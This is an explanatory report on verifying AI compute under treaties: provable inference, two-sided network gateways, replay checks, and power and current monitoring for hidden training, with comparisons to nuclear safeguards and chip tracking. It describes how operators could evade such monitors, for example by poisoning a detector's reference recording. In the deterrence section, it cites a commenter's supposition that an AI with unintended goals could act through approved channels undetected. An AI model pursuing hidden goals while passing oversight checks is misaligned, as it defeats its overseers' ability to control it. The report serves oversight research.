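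### FlashProve and proofs of inference

Proofs that a particular model produced an answer are much closer to practical use. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best zero-knowledge systems were thousands of times slower than running the model. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company developed with academic and industry partners. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

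The model's provider first publishes a commitment to the exact weights, then proves for each reply that those weights produced it. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system proves requests in batches after the model has answered. The computation required depends on how many weights the model uses for each token, not on the total. This helps with mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, on which Anthropic tested the system. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights per token. A single H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, for requests of up to 1,024 tokens.

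Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but they don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly.

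These results come from a working system, whereas most of the figures for the training design are projections. If somebody could prove training with the same relative overhead, proving all of Larch's run would occupy the same 10,000 chips for 10 to 13 years, so sampling would still be necessary.

FlashProve also addresses an easier problem, because the user is an outside witness. The user wrote the prompt and received the reply, so the provider can't substitute a conversation that never took place. But a proof that certain weights produced a reply doesn't show how the developer trained them.

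Razzaq says one possible use of FlashProve is to confirm that hardware is serving customers. A regulator could ask Larch to prove one reply in 10,000, chosen at random, which would add less than 1 per cent to the GPU time Larch spends on replies. Valid proofs would show that the declared model generated those replies, but not how many of Larch's chips were serving customers. The other chips could be training a new model.

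## Network taps that neither side has to trust

The tap in the zero-knowledge design helps only if both sides accept it. Suppose the United States and China have signed a treaty, and a Chinese agency is checking Larch's American data centre. (The roles would be reversed for data centres in China.) If the agency supplies the tap, a foreign device will be reading the conversations of Larch's customers, but if Larch supplies it, the agency has little reason to believe the hashes.

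In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device that combines parts from both sides and lets each side check the other's. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a complete verification system that includes taps like this. It is a working draft, published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute so that specialists could point out its mistakes.

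### One packet's route out of the building

When a customer asks Larch's model a question, the answer leaves the data centre as a stream of packets, each holding a piece of text and a header with addresses and other delivery details. Every cable between the chips and the outside world runs through a gateway device, so each packet must pass through one.

The device first writes random numbers over the values in a packet's header that the sender can choose freely, and it keeps a table of the changes so that the connection still works. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. These steps leave Larch much less scope to send anything besides the text.

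The device then hashes the text together with that of neighbouring packets. In one of Cankaya and colleagues' examples, each hash covers 150 packets of one token each. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. Larch has to record this grouping because it may later need to reproduce exactly those 150 packets. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work to replay. Very small groups would be easy to guess from their hashes, since a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens.

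The agency receives only the hash, with no timestamp from the device. Larch and the agency each record when the hash reaches them, which happens almost simultaneously, so neither has to rely on the other's clock. The packet itself continues across the internet to the customer in encrypted form. Larch stores the text for as long as the treaty requires, along with a manifest that lists what each group of hashes supposedly contains. The agency now has a dated commitment to everything that left through the gateway but can't read any of it.

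### Glass in place of a trusted chip

The agency relies on the processor that computes the hashes, so the agency supplies it. Larch has to make sure that the processor sends out only hashes. It uses an optical splitter, a piece of glass fibre that divides the light in a cable into two copies. One copy goes to Larch, which knows the text and can calculate the hash itself. If the processor sent a customer's message instead, Larch would see it.

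Larch also receives the agency's signal and retransmits it with its own equipment, so that only the hashes get through. Larch could alter the hashes at this step, so a second splitter sends a copy of the retransmitted signal back to the agency's processor, which compares it with the original.

The simplest splitters are fibres fused together. Both sides can examine one under a microscope, and it has no circuits in which someone could hide something. Electronics are much harder to agree on. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify how a chip was designed and made, which found no single technique that gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

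The random numbers in the headers also have to come from both sides, because a side that chose them alone could use them to send a message. They have to be unpredictable because predictable values help attackers hijack connections. Larch's device and the agency's device therefore each pick a number and commit to it before either reveals its choice. They then combine the two numbers by writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. If Larch picks 1011 and the agency picks 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, and it is random as long as at least one of them chose at random. The devices prepare the numbers in bulk so that packets don't have to wait, and use them in strict order. Each side can check through its own splitter that the right number went into each header.

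### Replaying an answer in a sealed room

Weeks later, the agency picks a stored hash at random and challenges Larch to account for it. In Cankaya's overview, the check happens in a sealed room inside Larch's own data centre, so the text and the weights never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The room holds three small clusters of computers, built from different parts and running different software. Larch trusts one, the agency trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Splitters give all three the same inputs.

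Each cluster hashes the text that Larch hands over and compares the result with the stored hash. It then reruns the model with the settings Larch declared to see whether it produces the same answer, and checks that answer against the treaty's rules. The clusters compare their verdicts and release one only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the verdict might contain only the hashes that the agency asked about.

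Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which the agency may not trust either. Cankaya would have the agency control them with a very simple computer of its own. This computer gives the chips the question and the weights but not the answer that Larch claims, so a sabotaged chip can't simply copy it. The simple computer then compares the chips' answer with Larch's.

Checking whether a model is on an approved list is easy, but judging what a customer used it for is harder. For this, Cankaya suggests AI "inspector agents" that read the samples and return a verdict. Because the records stay in storage, the agency can recheck old samples with better software, so a cheat also has to fool future inspectors.

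Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day, based on the measured speed of an older proof system on a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof were valid, the agency could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's answers broke the rules. However, the older system doesn't reproduce the GPUs' rounding.

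### What can still happen inside

The gateway controls only what leaves the building, so Larch could still train a second model on some of its chips. Cankaya and colleagues say that the gateway doesn't directly prevent undeclared work but makes it hard to bring out the results. Bringing out a model with 200 billion weights would mean sending 400 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and Larch would have to explain that traffic whenever the agency challenged one of its hashes. The protection is weaker when the valuable result is short, such as the answer to a single research question. Cankaya and colleagues don't expect to reduce leakage to zero.

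Detecting undeclared work takes other evidence. Replays can show how much chip time the declared work needed, though this proves little if many chips were idle. Cankaya suggests an optional memory challenge, in which the agency fills a server's memory with random data, then requests random pieces of it within a time limit. If the server returns them correctly and fast enough, there was no room for a secret model. Reading a server's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two thousand, so a delay could reveal that the server had stored the data elsewhere. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, during which they couldn't do other work. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that timing over a network can distinguish one AI server's memory from another's.

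The system depends on physical monitoring of the site, because any other connection to the outside would bypass the gateway. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the taps' cabling, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of the optical parts.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, objected that the system fails if a government and its companies can work together to build a secret data centre. Cankaya agreed that tracking chips is essential, but left it out of the design as a mostly political problem.

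### Deterring a cheat who has to stay hidden

No verification system is likely to stop every attack by a government with excellent hackers. Cankaya argues that it doesn't have to, borrowing the "covert adversary" model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary will cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. They are deterred when:

Chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

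Suppose a secret training run would be worth $10 billion to a government, and exposure would cost it $50 billion in sanctions and lost trade. If the chance of detection is above 20 per cent, the government would lose on average by cheating. Even a 2 per cent chance of discovering the run each day gives the agency an 87 per cent chance over 100 days.

A covert attacker is much easier to defend against than one who doesn't mind being noticed, because the covert attacker has to get past every check every time, while the other can keep trying until something works. But Cankaya acknowledges that covert attackers can rehearse in private on a copy of the system and use only the methods that worked reliably there.

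The model fails if a cheat has little to lose from getting caught. A government might be ready to leave the treaty openly, or expect to finish its run before anyone can respond. Cankaya adds in a note to the forum version that penalties have to come in time. One commenter raised the possibility that the cheat is the AI itself. An AI with goals its developers didn't intend could pursue them through approved channels, and its traffic would pass the checks because the record of its computation was accurate. The consequences of getting caught also might not deter it.

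### A fault or a lie

Deterrence also depends on recognising a violation. When a check fails, the cause may be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or software that misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. GPU errors create the same difficulty for auditors of zero-knowledge proofs. But under a treaty, repeated false accusations could end the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

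If Larch can't produce the text behind a hash, or the text gives a different hash, it has failed the challenge outright. If the replay gives a different answer, Larch may have declared false settings or run a different model, or the equipment may be at fault. If the three clusters give different results, no verdict is released, and someone has to find out which cluster is wrong.

Cankaya wants both sides to test the system first, to learn how often it fails when nobody has cheated. They would also agree in advance on a procedure in which Larch discloses more at each stage until the cause is clear. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account that Cankaya reviewed, suggests that a neutral party's computer could judge how serious the apparent violation is, or that a team of people could examine the data in person. The deterrent depends on this procedure, but Cankaya's overview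 leaves it to politics.

A commenter on the forum version doubted that engineering could solve this, because AI inspectors will raise false alarms and a cheat could keep violations rare enough to blend in until the agency learned to ignore the alarms. How well that strategy works depends on how precisely the agency knows the normal error rate. Suppose it checks 10,000 samples a day and 0.1 per cent fail innocently, or ten a day. If another 0.01 per cent fail because of undeclared work, that adds one a day, too few to notice in a week. Over a year, it adds 365 failures to an expected 3,650, about six times the usual random variation. The agency would notice that only if it was sure that the normal rate was 0.1 per cent and not 0.11 per cent, and it still wouldn't know which failures came from undeclared work.

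Governments would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. An article in War on the Rocks discusses the 1963 test-ban negotiations, when seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The two sides disagreed about how many inspections this required, and the article describes both numbers as political judgements about acceptable uncertainty. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

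### Costs and working hardware

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. It should take weeks or months to install and use parts that manufacturers already sell. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that verifying rules for data centres could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort. That estimate is longer than the installation time because developers must first finish and test the design.

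Storing the traffic looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around every token. A year of this traffic comes to 1,260 petabytes, which would fill 45,000 large hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is under 1 per cent of the price of the GPUs at $30,000 each. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since most of the bytes are packaging that Larch could compress or reconstruct.

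Nobody has built the gateway yet. A Python simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about an eight-thousandth of the traffic in that example. Dedicated hardware should be far faster. Other researchers have built a device that cleans headers at 100 gigabits a second, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 network devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Showing that the gateway can withstand attacks by specialists will be harder.

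Some related hardware is further along. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on H100 servers. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures, so those results should be more believable than a developer's own tests.

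The gateway works best on unencrypted traffic inside the data centre, but Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that this may conflict with the strictest security standard for AI companies. The gateway could hash encrypted traffic instead, and Larch would keep the keys so that the sealed room could decrypt the traffic later.

The burden that exact replay would place on developers is more disputed. One commenter on the forum version warned that a single unpredictable component in the software would break replay, that any update could also break it, and that developers would then have a strong incentive to move their work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that models already give identical results under fixed conditions in several widely used programs, and that the inference code for DeepSeek's V4 model is fully deterministic. Larch would mainly have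 to record its hardware, weights, software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes constantly while the model is running. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training.

### Whether to verify inference first

This difference is one reason many researchers want to begin with inference. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines inference-only verification as checking that monitored chips only run permitted models. This kind of verification could support a global pause on training. Training verification would check that training stays within agreed limits. It is harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Lui notes that AI 2040, a plan from the AI Futures Project, proposes starting with inference and adding training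 later. In the forum discussion, Cankaya also favoured this order, with audits of finished models in the meantime.

Inference is easier to monitor than training because each answer is a separate, small computation. A few hundred chips can serve a model without exchanging much data with the rest of the data centre, so taps at the edge of the group capture the relevant traffic. In training, thousands of chips exchange data with each other, so either the monitored area has to include all of them or the taps have to handle the much heavier traffic between them. *If you can't trust then verify* warns that replaying a training step would normally mean taking over the whole data centre. A smaller cluster could replay the steps more slowly. Larch's 10,000 chips complete 100 training steps in seven and a half minutes, and 72 similar chips would need about 17 hours. That is practical for an occasional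 check but not for thousands a day.

Training across several sites is even harder to verify. Cankaya suggests treating each data centre separately, requiring it to account for all its traffic, and sampling the cables between data centres at random. Cankaya expects future data centres to be large enough to make multi-site training unnecessary. That may be true commercially, but a developer that wants to evade a treaty has other reasons to split a run.

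David (in Somerville) argues that verification tools would let data centres restart after a treaty shut them down. With inference-only verification, developers could then serve customers during a pause on training, which would make the pause much cheaper. The cryptography is also more advanced for inference, where Anthropic already has a working prototype.

It is less clear how well such checks would prevent training. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, so chips that only run an approved model could still contribute to training elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, or recomputing outputs strictly enough, would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. It also estimates that developers would need at least a year to get around these measures, unless AI greatly sped up the research.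 That exception matters because such a speedup is one of the main reasons for wanting a pause. Wiping memory every few minutes also isn't possible yet if each wipe takes tens of minutes.

Lui warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to inference-only verification, but doesn't oppose work on it. If governments have no other tools, the main limit on training they can verify is a complete pause. A government willing to accept a cap on training but not a pause would have no verifiable agreement to sign.

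## Measuring the current a GPU draws

Inference-only verification needs a way to detect training hidden inside a single server, where a network tap can't reveal it. A chip can't compute without electricity, and an inspector can measure the current in a supply cable without relying on the chip, its software or its owner. Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tested how much a verifier could learn this way. The measurement worked well, but the verifier has to compare it with an earlier recording of permitted work, which can be wrong.

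### A coil around one cable

Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil around the cable supplying one Nvidia H200 GPU. The coil is a loop of wire in which a changing current in the cable produces a small voltage. Kimpson measured this voltage about 200,000 times a second and collected 23.4 hours of recordings over several days. The coil picks up the rapid fluctuations in current that different calculations cause, but it can't measure total power because it doesn't register a steady current.

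The GPU ran a small language model with 168 million weights. Kimpson counted idling, reading prompts and generating answers as permitted. Reading and generating produce different currents, because the chip's computing speed limits how fast it reads a prompt, while its memory limits how fast it generates an answer. Kimpson also recorded the current during both open and disguised training.

### Learning only what is permitted

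An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of everything it has to tell apart, so a verifier would need recordings of training, including training disguised in the ways an operator might try. One-class detection uses only examples of permitted work and measures how unusual each new reading is compared with them. A bank can similarly use a customer's normal spending to flag an odd payment, even if it has never seen that type of fraud.

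Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers, such as how its fluctuations divide between slow and fast. A program called an isolation forest then repeatedly split the permitted windows into groups at random values of these numbers. An unusual window takes fewer splits to separate from the rest than one that resembles many others, so a new window gets a higher score the fewer splits it needs, averaged over 500 rounds.

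The verifier also has to decide which scores are too high. Kimpson set the threshold using a second set of recordings of permitted work, so that 5 per cent of the windows in that set scored above it. The reference therefore includes both the recordings used to train the program and those used to set the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

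However, an alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8 per cent of the time the GPU spent on undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged every window of a run that did all the calculations of training but discarded the results. The method therefore suits an agreement under which operators must declare everything they run, as they would in an audited compute log.

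### Results with a complete reference

With all three kinds of permitted work in the reference, the program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, whatever the disguise. On a separate test day, the GPU's inference work concealed 188 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, probably because of the previous episode, so the median covers only new alarms. The number detected was the same at thresholds from 1 to 10 per cent.

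The detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time and processed no prompts, so there is little evidence about false alarms on a busy GPU. The scores were also close together, with permitted windows between 0.39 and 0.68 and everything else between 0.66 and 0.71. An operator who tailored a disguise to the detector might score below the threshold, but Kimpson didn't test this.

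### Loud and silent failures

Inspectors might record a GPU generating answers but forget to record it idling. When Kimpson left idling out of both parts of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU was idle. These false alarms made the monitor useless, but inspectors would notice the problem almost at once and could then record the GPU idling.

A corrupted reference is more dangerous. Suppose the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors record what they believe is inference. If the training falls in the first part of the reference, the program learns to treat training as normal. If it falls in the second part, it raises the threshold. For example, if the second part has 100 windows of permitted work, all scoring below 0.6, the threshold will be just under 0.6. If ten of those windows instead contain training that scores 0.7, the top 5 per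 cent of scores all come from training, and the threshold rises to 0.7.

Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings used to set the monitor's threshold made the monitor miss every window of the hidden run that most resembled permitted work. The added training raises the threshold, which also reduces false alarms, so the monitor seems to be working better than before.

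An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson left idling out of the first part but kept it in the second, idling looked so unusual that it pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on the declared work.

One safeguard is to run some training openly and check that the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the mistake with idling, because in that case the monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of open training. It wouldn't have exposed the 90 seconds of training, because the monitor missed the hidden run but still flagged more than 99 per cent of open training. The test therefore has to use training that resembles what an operator would hide. One-class detection can build the monitor without such examples, but the verifier needs them to test it.

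### Who should make the recording

The coil measures the current independently, so Larch can't enter a false reading. But the verifier can interpret the current only by comparing it with the reference recording. The verifier must also trust that this recording contains only permitted work, which is the kind of claim about Larch's machine that the coil was meant to check. The oracle problem therefore now affects the calibration instead of the daily readings. A corrupted reference would do more damage than a single false ledger entry, since every later check depends on it.

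Larch shouldn't make the recording alone. Scher and Thiergart, who proposed this kind of check, would give an inspector temporary access to the code while the operator runs its usual permitted work. Afterwards the inspector would need only the readings, until the work changed significantly. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the inspector may struggle to confirm that the code shown is the code running.

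Baker and colleagues suggest recording permitted work on the verifier's own hardware. This removes the opportunity to cheat, but the recording then has to match the current drawn by somebody else's chips, which Kimpson's results suggest could be difficult. A reference made from about four minutes of one day's recording flagged 11 per cent of the windows in the rest of that run, and 29 per cent of the windows in which the same GPU was generating answers on other days. Recording over several days helps, but Kimpson didn't test whether a reference works on another GPU.

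Inspectors might do better to make the recording themselves on Larch's GPUs. They could pick a few servers at random, disconnect them from the rest, load software that both sides have approved, and record for several days. Signed reports from the chips and replays of some of the answers would give more evidence of what ran. Both methods have weaknesses, but here they would have to withstand cheating for only a few days with inspectors in the room, rather than for years as under continuous monitoring.

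The inspectors would have to come back whenever Larch introduced a new model or changed its software enough to alter the current. Kimpson's reference covered one model, but a company that serves dozens would need a reference that covers them all. Kimpson likens the problem to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors can check a warhead against a template but first have to establish that the template came from a real warhead.

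### From one GPU to 10,000

Larch's model has about 1,200 times as many weights as Kimpson's, and its training run used 10,000 GPUs. Kimpson monitored one GPU and didn't test whether a single coil could cover several. If every GPU had its own coil and raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 10,000 of them would raise about 1,100 an hour, or 27,000 a day. The true rate could be much higher or lower:

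| Declared work | Hours tested | Alarms | Implied rate for 10,000 GPUs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 8.35 | 1 | 1,200 an hour | About 6,000 an hour |
| Generating answers | 0.475 | 0 | 0 an hour | About 63,000 an hour |

No inspectorate could investigate thousands of alarms an hour, even with an agreed procedure for ambiguous ones. To limit false alarms to ten a day across 10,000 GPUs, each GPU could raise only one every 24,000 hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 72,000 GPU-hours of permitted work without an alarm. That would take eight years on one GPU but only about seven hours on 10,000, so a trial in a real data centre could settle the question, provided that somebody could confirm the GPUs were doing only permitted work.

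The verifier could also ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run needs many GPUs at once. Kimpson's upper estimate is that an idle GPU spends about 0.1 per cent of its time in alarm. At that rate, about ten of 10,000 idle GPUs would be in alarm at any moment, and a hidden run on 500 would stand out. This works only if false alarms are independent, but a software update or a hot day might affect every GPU at once. Kimpson's program flagged 9 per cent of idle windows on one day and 0.1 per cent on another.

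Fitting every chip with a sensor would also be a large industrial project. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips, and that mass-producing sensors for them could take from many months to a couple of years.

### Labelled classifiers and built-in counters

Most earlier work trained classifiers on labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, also put a coil on one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models it hadn't learned from. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent when workloads were disguised in one way that its examples didn't include, but an extra rule raised it to at least 98 per cent.

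Kimpson refitted two versions of this classifier to Gargiulo and Kulp's data and applied them to the new recordings. One missed a hidden training run completely, and the other caught it but labelled all the permitted prompt reading as training. Kimpson's versions were less accurate than the originals even on the original data, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. But it shows that a classifier trained on labelled examples can also fail on permitted work that those examples don't cover.

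Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used a classifier that reads nine measurements Nvidia GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. It identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine GPU models, and it worked well on GPU models that weren't in its training data. This method would be far cheaper than fitting coils. But it wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the windows without training, so each check of 10,000 GPUs that weren't training would wrongly flag about 306 of them. The result assumes that the operator can't forge the measurements. A cloud company checking its customers can rely on that assumption more easily than a treaty inspector, who would need tamper-resistant hardware.

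### One meter for the whole building

A verifier could measure the power supply to the whole data centre instead of fitting thousands of sensors. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when its speed drifts. The program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1 per cent of windows without a large run. For a single meter, that is about three false alarms a day, which inspectors could handle.

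These results come from simulated data, and the smallest hidden run tested made up a fifth of the load. A run on 1 per cent of Larch's chips would be much harder to find. Other regular loads can also set off the alarm. A verifier would also have to set the threshold using either recordings known to contain no training, which brings back the calibration problem, or artificial recordings generated from each new reading.

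Power measurements are much weaker evidence of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that an Nvidia A100 could use 25 times as much energy on one operation as on another, depending mainly on the number format. Even if the verifier knew the format of the declared work, a power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the GPU's full capacity in that format. In an actual test, they hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity.

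The limit fell to 0.059 when they assumed that the verifier could re-run the declared work, knew the chip's clock speed and could rule out the kinds of hidden computation that use the least energy. No method for checking the clock speed is ready to deploy. If the same fraction applied to Larch's 100,000 chips, the hidden capacity would equal 5,900 chips running at peak speed, enough in the worst case to repeat Larch's declared run in about 35 days.

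## Nuclear safeguards and the search for undeclared compute

Current sensors, network taps and chips' signed reports cover only hardware that the verifier knows about. If Larch has an undeclared second data centre, its records for the first can be perfect and still leave out a whole training run. Nuclear inspectors discovered a similar gap in Iraq in 1991 and have been trying to close it ever since.

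### Iraq's accurate books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A country declares its material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they count and measure. In Iraq, they visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists what Iraq had declared there: two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site.

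After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it had that could contribute to nuclear weapons. Iraq first said it had nothing, then nine days later admitted to having some material. The first inspection team arrived in May 1991 and quickly located most of the material that the IAEA had been monitoring, and the records for that material were accurate.

But the inspectors also visited Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, and noticed that it had needed far more electricity than that would require. Soon after they left the country, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium. A second team tracked them to a military camp, where guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The team arrived at the next camp without warning. Guards again refused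 them entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment.

In July 1991, Iraq declared a large enrichment programme and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It had also cheated inside the facilities that inspectors visited. According to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), Iraq secretly made fuel, irradiated it in a declared reactor and separated six grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb.

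Larch could likewise hide work it runs on declared chips. Replays, taps and current sensors are meant to catch that, but they would not help find an undeclared computing site, the equivalent of Tarmiya.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, safeguards had worked well on declared material, but the agency wasn't well equipped to detect undeclared material. The agency began to use satellite images and environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect dust and other traces for a laboratory to analyse. In 1997 it also approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors information about a country's whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and access to more of it.

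With the wider access, inspectors took samples at three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each, the IAEA reports.

Showing that a country has no hidden nuclear material is still much harder than showing that its declared material is in place. In 2024, 137 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. A later EU statement gives the figures as 75 and 63.

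The United States and China, the most likely parties to an AI treaty, have never had to show that they have no undeclared nuclear material. They are among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's conclusion for these states covers only material in selected facilities. An AI agreement that required both governments to prove they had no hidden data centres would therefore go further than nuclear safeguards do.

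### Counting chips from the factory

Two taxonomies are useful for judging how far similar methods could work for AI. Ansari (2026) rates hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term, needing research, or speculative. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a data centre has to be before each method fails.

| Evidence | What it shows independently of the developer | Readiness |
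|---|---|---|
| Factory and shipping counts | How many chips exist and who received them | Technically sufficient today, in Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement |
| Cloud billing records | Which customers rented chips, and for how long | Deployable now, according to Ansari, but they omit chips a developer owns |
| Location signals | Roughly where a responding chip is | Some software exists, but no legal requirement yet |
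| Satellite images | Large cooling equipment | Reliable above about 10 megawatts |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for recognising AI, according to Ansari |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Sites and work that nobody declared | Hard to estimate from public information |

Factory counts are the most promising because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Any factory that couldn't be included would have to stop production.

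Nobody can produce an advanced AI chip as a by-product of something else, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for such chips infeasible for now. Nuclear inspectors never had this advantage. Iraq bought some of its unreported uranium abroad and extracted the rest from phosphate ore while making fertiliser.

A registry then has to track the chips after delivery. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how this works for nuclear material. Each facility itemises its material by type, quantity, form and location, and the IAEA compares the list with its own inspections. A data centre could submit a similar list of its chips, servers, memory and networking equipment, but the list would be only another statement by the developer until somebody inspected the building.

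Krawec rates the feasibility of this idea as low, because no international body has the power to demand the lists. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking, but they assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. The two judgements are compatible, because counting chips is technically easy compared with verifying claims about a training run, but governments still have to be persuaded to allow it.

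### Checking where a chip is

A registry goes out of date as soon as someone moves a chip. One remedy is to have the chip answer a signal from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The chip also has to sign its answer, or any nearby computer could reply for it. A smuggler who extracted the signing key could still move the chip and have another computer sign the answers from the approved address.

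The US Congress is considering a requirement of this kind, mainly to stop companies from smuggling chips to China. The Chip Security Act would accept inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ greatly in strength, since an attestation is the company's own report, while a location signal at least comes from the chip.

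The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for confirmation.

Nvidia already has software that may reveal the country a chip is in. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the company announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. It seems unlikely to prevent it while the tool is optional, since a smuggler has no reason to use it.

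The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support for a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes his support as the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congressional leaders hadn't yet published the final text.

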